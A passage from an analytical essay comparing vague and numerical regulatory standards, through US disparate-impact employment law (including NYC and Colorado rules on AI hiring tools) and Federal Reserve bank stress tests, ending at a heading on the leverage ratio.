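The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Before 1965, the Duke Power Company had let black employees at a North Carolina plant work only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new recruits for the better jobs to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of black men. Employees hired before these requirements were doing the same jobs well without having met them.

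The Court ruled against Duke Power and called "business necessity" the touchstone. It did not say how necessary a practice had to be, and lawyers have argued over this ever since. "Necessity" suggests that the business could hardly manage without the practice, but the Court also wrote that a requirement need only be related to job performance, which is much easier to show.

In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Two different sets of federal guidelines existed at the time, and the agencies wanted a single federal position, according to the notice of adoption, EEOC's *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. Under their four-fifths guideline, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's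 selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 men who apply and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

which is below 0.8, so the guideline flags the process. This does not prove a violation. It means that the employer will probably have to justify its selection method, usually with a validation study that checks whether people who score well on a test also do the job well. The agencies specified the paperwork for these studies closely. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the guidelines, counts 34 "essential" items for one common type of study. But the guidelines set no minimum for how closely scores and performance must match, so the final judgement stays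 open.

An employer can therefore win with a ratio of 0.67 or lose with one of 0.85. In practice, the ratio has worked more like a screening test for employers and agencies than a complete pass/fail metric.

### When the ratio and a significance test disagree

Courts often use a significance test instead of the ratio, or alongside it. The test asks how likely a gap at least this large would be if the employer had treated both groups alike. One common version divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

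z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 0.5 and the standard error is about 0.071, so z is 0.20 / 0.071, or 2.8. Courts tend to take a disparity seriously when z is above about 2, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty. The ratio and the test give the same result here, but their results can differ when the number of applicants changes.

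| Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths guideline | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 | Flags | Significant |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | Flags | Not significant |
| 600 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.7 | Does not flag | Significant |

The ratio ignores sample size, so it is unreliable for small employers. If the firm with ten applicants of each sex had hired one more woman, its ratio would have risen to 0.83. If the firm gave every applicant the same 50 percent chance of being hired, one sex or the other would fall below the four-fifths line about 56 percent of the time. With 100 applicants of each sex, that would happen about 11 percent of the time. The significance test has the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants it will detect a difference too small to matter.

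The agencies wrote exceptions into the guidelines. A gap smaller than the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. These exceptions make the standard fairer but less measurable, since two competent outsiders can calculate the same ratio and disagree about whether an exception applies.

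The result also depends on whether the test compares hiring rates or rejection rates. An employer that hires 95 percent of men and 90 percent of women has a comfortable hiring-rate ratio of 0.95, but it rejects women twice as often as men.

### Which part employers fought

Businesses opposed disparate-impact rules before the rules included a numerical ratio. The US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Duke Power in *Griggs*. After that case, employers complained mostly that validation was expensive and that it was hard to know when a study would satisfy a court.

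The 1978 guidelines gave employers some relief through the "bottom line" rule. If an employer's whole selection process met the four-fifths guideline, agencies would usually not examine the individual steps. An employer could use a test that excluded many black applicants, as long as it made up the difference later in the process.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state tried to use the bottom line, its final promotion figures, as a legal defence. Candidates for promotion to supervisor had to pass a written test, which about 54 percent of black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates did, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 black candidates (23 percent) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14 percent), so the final result favoured black candidates. Four black employees who had failed the test sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them by 5 votes to 4, because Title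 VII protects individuals, and a fair overall result does not justify excluding a person with an unjustified test.

In *Teal*, Connecticut argued that its overall promotion totals should settle the case, while its employees wanted the court to examine the selection process that produced them. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Connecticut, which the EEOC declined to join. Because Connecticut is a government, the case is limited evidence about industry, but any employer whose totals looked good would have the same incentive to rely on them. In dissent, Justice Powell warned that employers who could not afford to validate their tests properly might simply hire by quota.

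Many large companies were already using numerical targets. Since the early 1970s, the federal government had required its contractors to set goals and timetables for hiring women and minorities where they employed too few. In 1985 some officials in the Reagan administration wanted to end that requirement, and the National Association of Manufacturers defended it. Fortune's *Businessmen Like to Hire by the Numbers* (1985) reported that about 95 percent of surveyed chief executives of large companies said they would keep using numerical objectives whatever the government required. This counts against a simple version of the exposure hypothesis. However, companies set these goals themselves and could miss them without breaking the law if they had tried in good faith, so the control hypothesis explains the executives' answers at least as well.

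The next big dispute was over the open-ended part. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), mostly non-white workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that the companies' better jobs went mainly to white people. The Supreme Court said this was the wrong comparison, because many cannery workers might not have been qualified for those jobs or wanted them. It required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. It also made the employer's defence much easier. A practice no longer had to be essential to the business, and workers had to disprove the employer's justification, which many courts had expected the employer to prove.

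Congress tried to reverse much of this in a 1990 bill. President George H. W. Bush called it a quota bill and vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. The bill contained no numerical threshold, but its business necessity standard was strict and vague. Critics objected that employers who found the standard too hard to meet would avoid lawsuits by making their hiring figures match the population. Business groups also fought provisions that would let victims of intentional discrimination seek damages from a jury, which would have raised costs however business necessity was defined.

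In early 1991, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, tried to negotiate a compromise with civil rights groups. It withdrew from the talks that April after criticism from the White House and other business groups. Large companies seem to have been more willing to settle than the administration or small firms, perhaps because they already had personnel departments and hiring goals.

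The Senate passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 by 93 votes to 5. The act returned the burden of proof to employers, who must show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define either phrase, which fits Diver's point that a loose formula lets legislators put off a conflict over values. It also did not write the four-fifths ratio into the statute.

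Employers thus put more effort into the meaning of business necessity, the burden of proof and damages than into the ratio. This is roughly what the cost hypothesis predicts, since those three issues determined how often employers would lose and how much they would pay, while the ratio determined only when a dispute would begin.

### How firms gave the vague duty a meaning

A vague duty also gave employers a chance to influence what compliance meant. Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, surveyed 346 organisations about the offices and written policies they had created in response to civil rights law. Because the law described compliance loosely, organisations could respond with visible signs of good faith, such as an equal-opportunity office, without necessarily changing whom they hired or promoted.

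According to Edelman and colleagues, personnel managers and lawyers recommended internal complaint procedures as protection against lawsuits, at first with little legal basis, and many firms adopted them. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims partly by showing that it had a reasonable complaint procedure that the employee had failed to use. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues read 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

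Dobbin reached a similar conclusion from companies' personnel practices. *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets* (Dobbin, Sutton, Meyer and Scott, 1993) used the histories of 279 organisations to show that civil rights law encouraged the spread of formal promotion systems, such as written job descriptions and regular performance reviews. In *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), Dobbin argued that personnel managers largely worked out what equal opportunity meant in practice, and that courts and agencies then approved many of their inventions.

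This resembles the model by Kotowski and colleagues, in which a large bank's own conduct determined what the regulator could reasonably require. Such influence over the requirement gives firms a good reason to prefer a vague duty. But much of Edelman's court evidence concerns intentional discrimination and harassment, where a judge decides whether an employer behaved reasonably. Under disparate-impact rules, firms had less room to define compliance for themselves, because a complaint procedure doesn't change the pass rates on a test.

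### The case that vagueness led to hiring by numbers

Critics of disparate impact say its vagueness burdens firms. Almost any job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer can rarely be sure of winning in court. Gail Heriot, a law professor whose work the Office of Legal Counsel relied on, argued that the doctrine makes nearly every hiring practice presumptively illegal. An employer's safest response may be to adjust hiring until the ratio looks acceptable.

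In the example of 60 men and 40 women, the employer could validate its test, which might be expensive and still fail to persuade a judge. Or it could give five of the men's places to women. It would then hire 55 men and 45 women, a ratio of 0.82, without improving the test. This would be gaming in the ordinary sense, and it would be illegal because the employer would have chosen those people by sex.

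The law has made such adjustments harder. In the 1980s, many public employment offices ranked each applicant's test score only against the scores of applicants of the same race, which narrowed the gaps between groups. The 1991 Act banned this. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. About 58 percent of white candidates for lieutenant had passed, against 32 percent of black candidates, a ratio of about 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that throwing them out was discrimination, because a large statistical gap alone did not give the city a strong enough reason to think it would have lost such a lawsuit.

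It is hard to tell how many firms hired by numbers because they feared this doctrine. The executives in the 1985 survey might have used targets because of federal contracts, public relations or a sincere wish to hire more widely. Selmi (2006), in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?*, found that plaintiffs won only about a quarter of the trial-court cases he examined and a fifth of the appeals. A well-informed employer might therefore have worried less than critics suppose. Still, firms may respond to the cost of a lawsuit as much as to the chance of losing it, and the cases Selmi examined don't include employers who changed their practices to avoid being sued. Edelman's findings and the critics' argument can both be right, since a large company might set up an equal-opportunity office to satisfy judges and also watch its ratios.

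### New York City's published ratios

Hiring software has renewed attention to the impact ratio. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how disparate-impact law might apply to AI tools for selecting applicants, but the agency removed the document from its website in January 2025.

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have it independently audited every year and publish the impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law is unusually relevant to the exposure hypothesis because it requires employers to measure and publish these ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

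Employers and software companies sent many comments on the city's draft rules, and the city postponed enforcement twice. Much of the argument was about which tools the law should cover and whether enough qualified auditors existed. The final rules covered a tool only if the employer relied on it alone, gave it more weight than any other factor or let it overrule human judgement. An employer can usually claim that its recruiters make the decision, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

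Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law also requires. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called the result null compliance because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

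Firms also had a financial reason to keep bad results private. The first fine is at most $500, though fines can accumulate daily, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive lawsuit under Title VII. Keeping bad results private fits the exposure hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if firms were just comparing expected costs.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors and the agency disagreed about who had to publish the impact ratio, even though the ratio itself may be easy to calculate.

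### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a more open-ended standard. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. It covered important decisions in employment, lending, housing, health care and other areas. The Act included a partial safe harbour. Companies that followed specified steps, such as running a risk-management programme and assessing each system's effects, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the state attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. Proposals for developers of the most powerful AI models use similar duties of care.

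Technology companies, investors and business groups campaigned against this law, which counts against the idea that companies accept vague duties. They complained about unclear definitions and the cost of the assessments, and small firms said they could not afford to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. He objected in particular that it regulated outcomes regardless of intent, which is an objection to disparate impact itself.

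Colorado's legislature failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The new version is due to start in January 2027 and drops the duty of care. It focuses on telling people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explaining unfavourable decisions and letting them ask for human review.

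Industry fought Colorado's vague duty harder than New York's requirement to publish ratios, which counts against the exposure hypothesis. But Colorado's law was also much stricter. It covered many more decisions and companies, carried fines of up to $20,000 per violation and would have required continuing work on every high-risk system. Most employers in New York could apparently do nothing to comply without hearing from the city.

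### What federal agencies did in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. In September the EEOC said it would end investigations of complaints that relied only on disparate impact, according to a letter of protest from Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees workplace law. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

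The most important step for employers came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions by race. Its lawyers argued that disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. In their reading, an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. They criticised the guidelines' validation requirements at length but never mentioned the four-fifths ratio.

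Other changes followed quickly:

- In July, the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, as OPM announced.
- The EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, noted that it had required them since 1966.
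- In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC also planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves, making a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, but the agency had not published a final rule by early December.

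The 1991 Act remains in force. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counted four states that had recently written disparate impact, the Uniform Guidelines or both into law. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warned that rescinding the guidelines would remove employers' safe harbour for validated tests but not their liability.

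### Employers and the doctrine's political opponents

The case for these changes came mainly from people who think the doctrine encourages racial preferences, rather than from business lobbyists. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, praised the Justice Department's opinion for removing a legal weapon behind diversity quotas. The article also reports that lawyers and economists who advise employers recommended that companies keep checking their hiring data.

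Employers' advisers and professional associations mostly sounded worried. SHRM, the association of human resources managers, described the guidelines as a framework that employers had relied on for 50 years and said the changes had created a complicated environment. CWC, an employers' compliance association, advised its members in *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* to be cautious about changing their practices. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members design hiring tests, strongly opposed rescinding the guidelines, arguing that this would expose employers to legal challenges and make those challenges harder to defend against.

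These reactions support the certainty hypothesis, but they should be discounted somewhat. Lawyers, consultants and test designers have a financial reason to defend the guidelines, because they earn money by helping employers follow them. Companies that are pleased to see the guidelines go may prefer not to say so in public. Some seem to have changed their behaviour already, since the economists interviewed by Bloomberg Government had seen fewer new clients asking for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years.

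In October 2024, before the change of administration, the EEOC asked for comments on renewing the record-keeping required by the guidelines. It received none in 60 days, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. This is weak evidence that employers did not strongly object to measurement. Routine renewals rarely attract attention, but this one covered the records needed to calculate an impact ratio, and employers with a strong objection could have raised it with little effort.

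Employers objected loudly to a different measurement, the pay data that the EEOC decided in 2016 to add to its annual workforce reports. The agency wanted to compare the earnings of men and women and of different racial groups. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups fought the plan, and the White House suspended it in 2017, though a court revived it for a time in 2019. The reports set no limit on pay gaps, so no employer could fail them. The opposition therefore looks like resistance to exposure, but the new form also required far more data than the old one, and employers complained about the cost of filling it in.

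## Stress tests of large banks

For most of the 2010s, the largest American banks faced a numerical test and an open-ended one in the same annual review. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, ran both tests, named the banks that failed and could block dividends at a bank that failed either one. Because the regulator, publicity and penalty were the same, the banks' reactions to the two tests are about as close to a controlled comparison as real regulation allows. Banks first fought the open-ended test, and later sued to make the numerical one more precise.

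### From scenario to dividend

The US government improvised its first stress test in 2009 to restore confidence in the banks, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury at the time. The test became annual in 2011 (Cook, 2026, *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

Each test starts with an invented recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. The Fed collects detailed data on each bank's loans, securities and trading positions, and uses its own statistical models to project the bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters. It then calculates how much capital the bank would have left:

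capital ratio after stress = (starting capital + revenue − losses − payouts) / risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets count each asset by its risk, so an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero. A bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets must stay at or above a minimum throughout the nine quarters. For the highest-quality capital, the minimum is 4.5 percent.

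Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital, a ratio of 12 percent. By the worst quarter of the scenario, it has earned $40 billion and lost $75 billion, leaving $85 billion of capital, or 8.5 percent. In the 2010s the Fed also assumed that the bank would keep paying its planned dividends and share buybacks. If those payouts came to $45 billion, the bank would end up with 4 percent and fail. The Fed let banks see preliminary results and cut their planned payouts once, so this bank could still pass by cutting its payouts to $40 billion.

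In 2020 the Fed replaced this pass-or-fail decision with a capital requirement for each bank, called the stress capital buffer. The Fed explained that banks no longer had to fund nine quarters of planned dividends in advance. The buffer equals the fall in the ratio under stress plus four quarters of dividends, with a floor of 2.5 percent. The example bank's ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points. If a year's dividends cost $8 billion, or 0.8 points, its buffer is 4.3 percent and its total requirement is 4.5 + 4.3 = 8.8 percent. The largest banks also face a surcharge.

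A bank that falls below its capital requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses. With capital at 8.5 percent, the example bank could pay out at most 60 percent of its recent profits. The limit would tighten to 40 percent, then 20 percent and then zero as its capital fell further. As with the indicators for nuclear plants, the requirement determines when the government restricts a firm, and falling below it is not itself a violation.

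### Two ways to fail

Before 2020, the Fed could make a quantitative objection to a bank's plan if the bank's capital ratio fell too low in the scenario. It could make a qualitative objection if it judged the bank's planning unreliable, for instance because of poor data or weak assumptions behind its loss estimates. A bank with plenty of capital could therefore have its plan rejected. In 2015 Deutsche Bank's main American subsidiary had the highest post-stress capital ratio of any bank tested, almost 35 percent, but the Fed rejected its plan because of weaknesses in how it identified risks and projected losses.

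| Year | Banks tested | Failed on the numbers | Failed on planning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| 2015 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

In 2016 all 33 banks passed the quantitative part of the stress tests, but the American subsidiaries of Deutsche Bank and Santander failed on qualitative grounds. It was Santander's third failure in a row.

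The Fed sometimes used discretion in applying the numerical requirements too. In 2018, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley planned payouts that would have taken them below a required capital ratio. Because a one-off effect of the new tax law had reduced their capital, the Fed did not object to their plans as long as they kept payouts near recent levels.

### The campaign against the qualitative objection

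Failing the qualitative review could be expensive. In March 2014 the Fed rejected Citigroup's capital plan even though the bank had passed the quantitative test, and Citigroup's shares fell by about 5 percent the next day. The bank later put the extra cost of preparing for the next test at about $180 million for the second half of that year.

Banks complained that they could not tell what would satisfy the Fed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, largely agreed in a November 2016 review. It found that the Fed had not disclosed enough about its qualitative assessments for people to understand how the Fed reached its decisions. The GAO wanted the Fed to explain its method better but did not recommend abolishing the assessments.

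In June 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned qualitative objections, though it never became law. That month the Treasury also recommended that the Fed stop rejecting plans on qualitative grounds alone. The Fed had already exempted 21 smaller and less complex banks. In March 2019 it limited the objection to banks that were fairly new to the test, which left five American subsidiaries of foreign banks, and said it would phase the objection out for them too. It explained that most large banks had become much better at planning.

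The exposure hypothesis does not easily explain this campaign. Failing either part of the test was public and could stop a bank from paying dividends, but banks tried to remove the qualitative part and not the quantitative one. The cost hypothesis explains this well. Nine of the ten objections between 2014 and 2018 were qualitative, so banks had good reason to attack that part, whatever its form.

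Some evidence suggests that banks disliked publicity. In early 2012 the Clearing House, then a leading trade group for large banks, urged the Fed to publish less detail about individual banks' results, warning of harm to the banks and to markets. After 2019 the Fed continued to judge how banks planned, through confidential ratings, so part of what the banks gained was that the Fed would no longer announce a bad judgement.

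### The lawsuit over undisclosed models

With the qualitative objection mostly gone, the banks turned their opposition to the numerical test. This test was less measurable than it looked. It produced a requirement precise to a tenth of a percentage point, but competent outside analysts could not have reproduced the result, even with all of a bank's data, because the Fed published only partial descriptions of its models.

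Requirements could also change a lot from year to year. Goldman Sachs had a stress capital buffer of 6.2 percent in 2024, after a successful appeal, and in August 2025 the Federal Reserve announced a new buffer of 3.4 percent. The difference was roughly $20 billion of capital. In a later comment letter, Goldman Sachs blamed "opaque" models for this volatility and said the uncertainty affected its capital planning and its choice of businesses.

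On 23 December 2024, the Fed promised to make the test more transparent and the requirements less volatile, citing the "evolving legal landscape" (Federal Reserve, 2024). Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had stopped judges from deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. On 24 December, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the Fed in Ohio together with the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups. They argued that the models and scenarios set binding requirements, so the Fed had to publish them and invite comments before using them. They said they had to sue then because a legal deadline was about to pass.

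The two sides agreed to pause the case in May 2025, when the Fed promised to disclose its models in full, according to Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. The Fed published the models that October, along with proposals for annual public comment. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reported a 6–1 vote for the proposals and said that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to prompt them.

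The banks still wanted more precision. In a February 2026 letter, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other trade groups welcomed the proposals but asked the Fed to replace phrases such as "will endeavor" and "expects to" with binding rules, which they called "firming up discretionary language" (FindKnowDo, *Trade Groups Urge Fed to Revise Stress Test Framework*). The Fed had offered to seek comment on "material" changes to its models, but the groups wanted a say on every change because small changes can add up. They had complained separately that the proposals would give the Fed "inordinate discretion" over scenarios (ABA Banking Journal).

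The letter also cites the legal doctrine against vague laws, which Stanko used in Montana to overturn his speeding conviction under a law that set no numerical speed limit. The banks were given a number, but objected that they could not see how it was derived.

The trade groups were willing to give up some openness for a more convenient date, though. The Fed had proposed basing the tests on banks' balance sheets at the end of September, which would leave more time for public comment. The groups preferred the end of December, when banks already close their books and finish their plans for the coming year. To keep that date, they were willing to accept a comment period of only 15 days on each year's scenarios, although they conceded that this would ordinarily be too short.

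### The case for secrecy

The main argument for keeping the models secret is that banks could otherwise adjust their portfolios to the test, as carmakers tuned engines to a published driving cycle. Suppose the Fed's model projects a 6 percent loss on all commercial property loans. A bank has lent $50 billion on offices and $50 billion on warehouses, and knows from its own data that in a recession it would lose 10 percent on the offices and 2 percent on the warehouses. Its total loss would be $6 billion, which matches the model's projection. But once the bank knows the model, it can replace the warehouse loans with office loans, which pay more interest. It would then lose $10 billion in a recession, while the test would still project $6 billion.

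The Federal Reserve had worried for years about revealing how its stress test works. In a 2019 notice about disclosing more, it reported warnings that too much detail would let firms "reverse-engineer the stress test". As a compromise, it published some equations and the loss rates for broad groups of loans.

In the model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), secrecy can also deter investments that would benefit society, because a bank that does not know how the regulator will treat an asset may avoid it for fear of failing the test. For example, a bank might refuse to finance sound warehouses because it suspects that the Fed treats all commercial property harshly. The regulator can reduce this problem by making a secret test easier to pass. Even so, some disclosure can be better than none, for instance when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage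 of capital would do little damage, though full publication is not always best either.

There is little direct evidence on how banks respond to the Fed's models, because the full models have been public only since October 2025. Several studies do suggest that banks adjust to whatever they can predict:

- Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that a bank's projected losses in one year were a good guide to its projected losses in the next. Banks could therefore learn a fair amount about the models without seeing them.
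- Cornett and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter on which the test was based. The difference later reversed.
- Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) studied the surcharge for the largest banks, which depends on a published formula and mostly on year-end data. They found that banks lowered their scores by cutting back on derivatives in the fourth quarter.

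The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its whole stress test in 2001, including the equations. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator never updated the model's estimates of how borrowers would behave, although mortgage lending changed enormously. Its scenario for house prices was also too mild. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Having to put every change through formal rule-making probably discouraged the regulator from updating the model, though publishing the test did not necessarily cause the neglect.

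Supporters of disclosure expect it to improve the models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Waller (2025) argued that disclosure would bring feedback and build confidence that the process was fair. Outsiders may well find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed, and the banks know their own loans better than anyone. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Lisa Cook, who voted for the changes, accepted that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets.

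### The rules of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Fed announced final rules that largely followed its proposals. The board had adopted them by 6 votes to 1, with Barr against (Federal Reserve voting record, 2026). Wallstreetcn's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026) described the main changes. The Fed will seek comment every year on its scenarios, but only on material changes to its models, so the trade groups did not get a say on every change. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count. This should make it harder for them to prepare for a single known shock.

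From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about half, which is roughly what averaging alone would do. If x is a bank's result in a given year, the change in the two-year average is

(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

When the requirement is based on the average of two years' results, its change from one year to the next is half the difference between results two years apart, because the middle year counts in both averages. If results don't follow a trend, the requirement will typically change by half as much as it did before averaging. Goldman Sachs's buffer would have fallen from 6.2 percent to 4.8 percent instead of 3.4 percent.

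The Fed could have averaged the results and kept its models secret. Banks' requirements would then have been much steadier, but banks still could not have worked out how a new loan would change their requirement before making it.

Barr had voted against the proposals in October 2025. In his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated and buy temporary hedges that reduced losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. He expected banks to rely on the Fed's models instead of improving their own, which could leave many of them holding the same assets and missing the same risks. He also objected that the Fed had published the models before asking whether it should, since it could not make them secret again.

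Barr objects that public comment could become a "one-way ratchet". Suppose the Fed's models overestimate losses by $1 billion on each of five types of loan and underestimate them by $1 billion on each of five others, so the total is correct. Banks have an incentive to report only the overestimates. If the Fed corrects only those, its projected losses will be $5 billion too low, even though every comment was accurate. Academics or consumer groups could report the underestimates, but they have less data than the banks and less money at stake.

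Some critics want the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise and wanted supervisors to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr had suggested something similar in his September 2025 speech. If the Fed separated the capital buffers from the test results, it could change the test without changing any bank's legal requirement.

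### Did banks mainly want lower requirements?

The campaign for transparency might simply have been a respectable way to ask for lower capital requirements. Barr calculated that three of the new models, for credit, market and operational risk, would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion. Higher projected ratios lead to smaller buffers. In their February 2026 letter, the trade groups asked regulators to reconsider the "overall calibration" of capital requirements. Many of their technical suggestions, such as recognising more hedges and guarantees and avoiding double counting, would also tend to reduce projected losses.

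Regulators were loosening other capital rules at the same time. In a June 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, Barr put the reduction for the eight largest banks at 6 percent. Bao reported that large banks passed that year's stress test and then announced record payouts to shareholders.

However, Fed staff wrote in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Federal Reserve, 2025) that the changes should not materially alter total requirements. They expected a new revenue model to offset most of the effect of the other three changes. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on figures from the banks, which would have a reason to make those figures look better. The Fed is already asking for comments on another version of part of that model, so it is too early to know who was right.

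Transparency may also have delayed a cut in requirements. In February 2026 the Fed froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could recalculate them with models that had been through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr objected to keeping the buffers at "outdated levels". The June test showed the smallest fall in capital since 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Without the freeze, many banks' buffers would probably have shrunk.

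Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, called Barr's alternative "poor policy" and a retreat from the Fed's promises of transparency. This reaction is harder to interpret, because banks that mainly wanted predictable requirements might have welcomed a buffer that no longer depended on each year's test. The Institute may have feared that Barr would set the buffer too high, or that a test without published models would still influence supervisors in private.

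Banks could easily have wanted both lower and more predictable requirements. The Fed's current leaders are fairly sympathetic to the industry, so a bank that cared only about next year's requirement would have little reason to limit the Fed's discretion. But stricter officials may eventually replace them, which is the risk Montagnes and Wolton identified, and binding rules would make it harder for those officials to reverse the changes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed making the requirements more predictable, saying, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

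A good test would be to offer banks fully published models in exchange for clearly higher requirements, but nobody has made that offer.

### The leverage ratio

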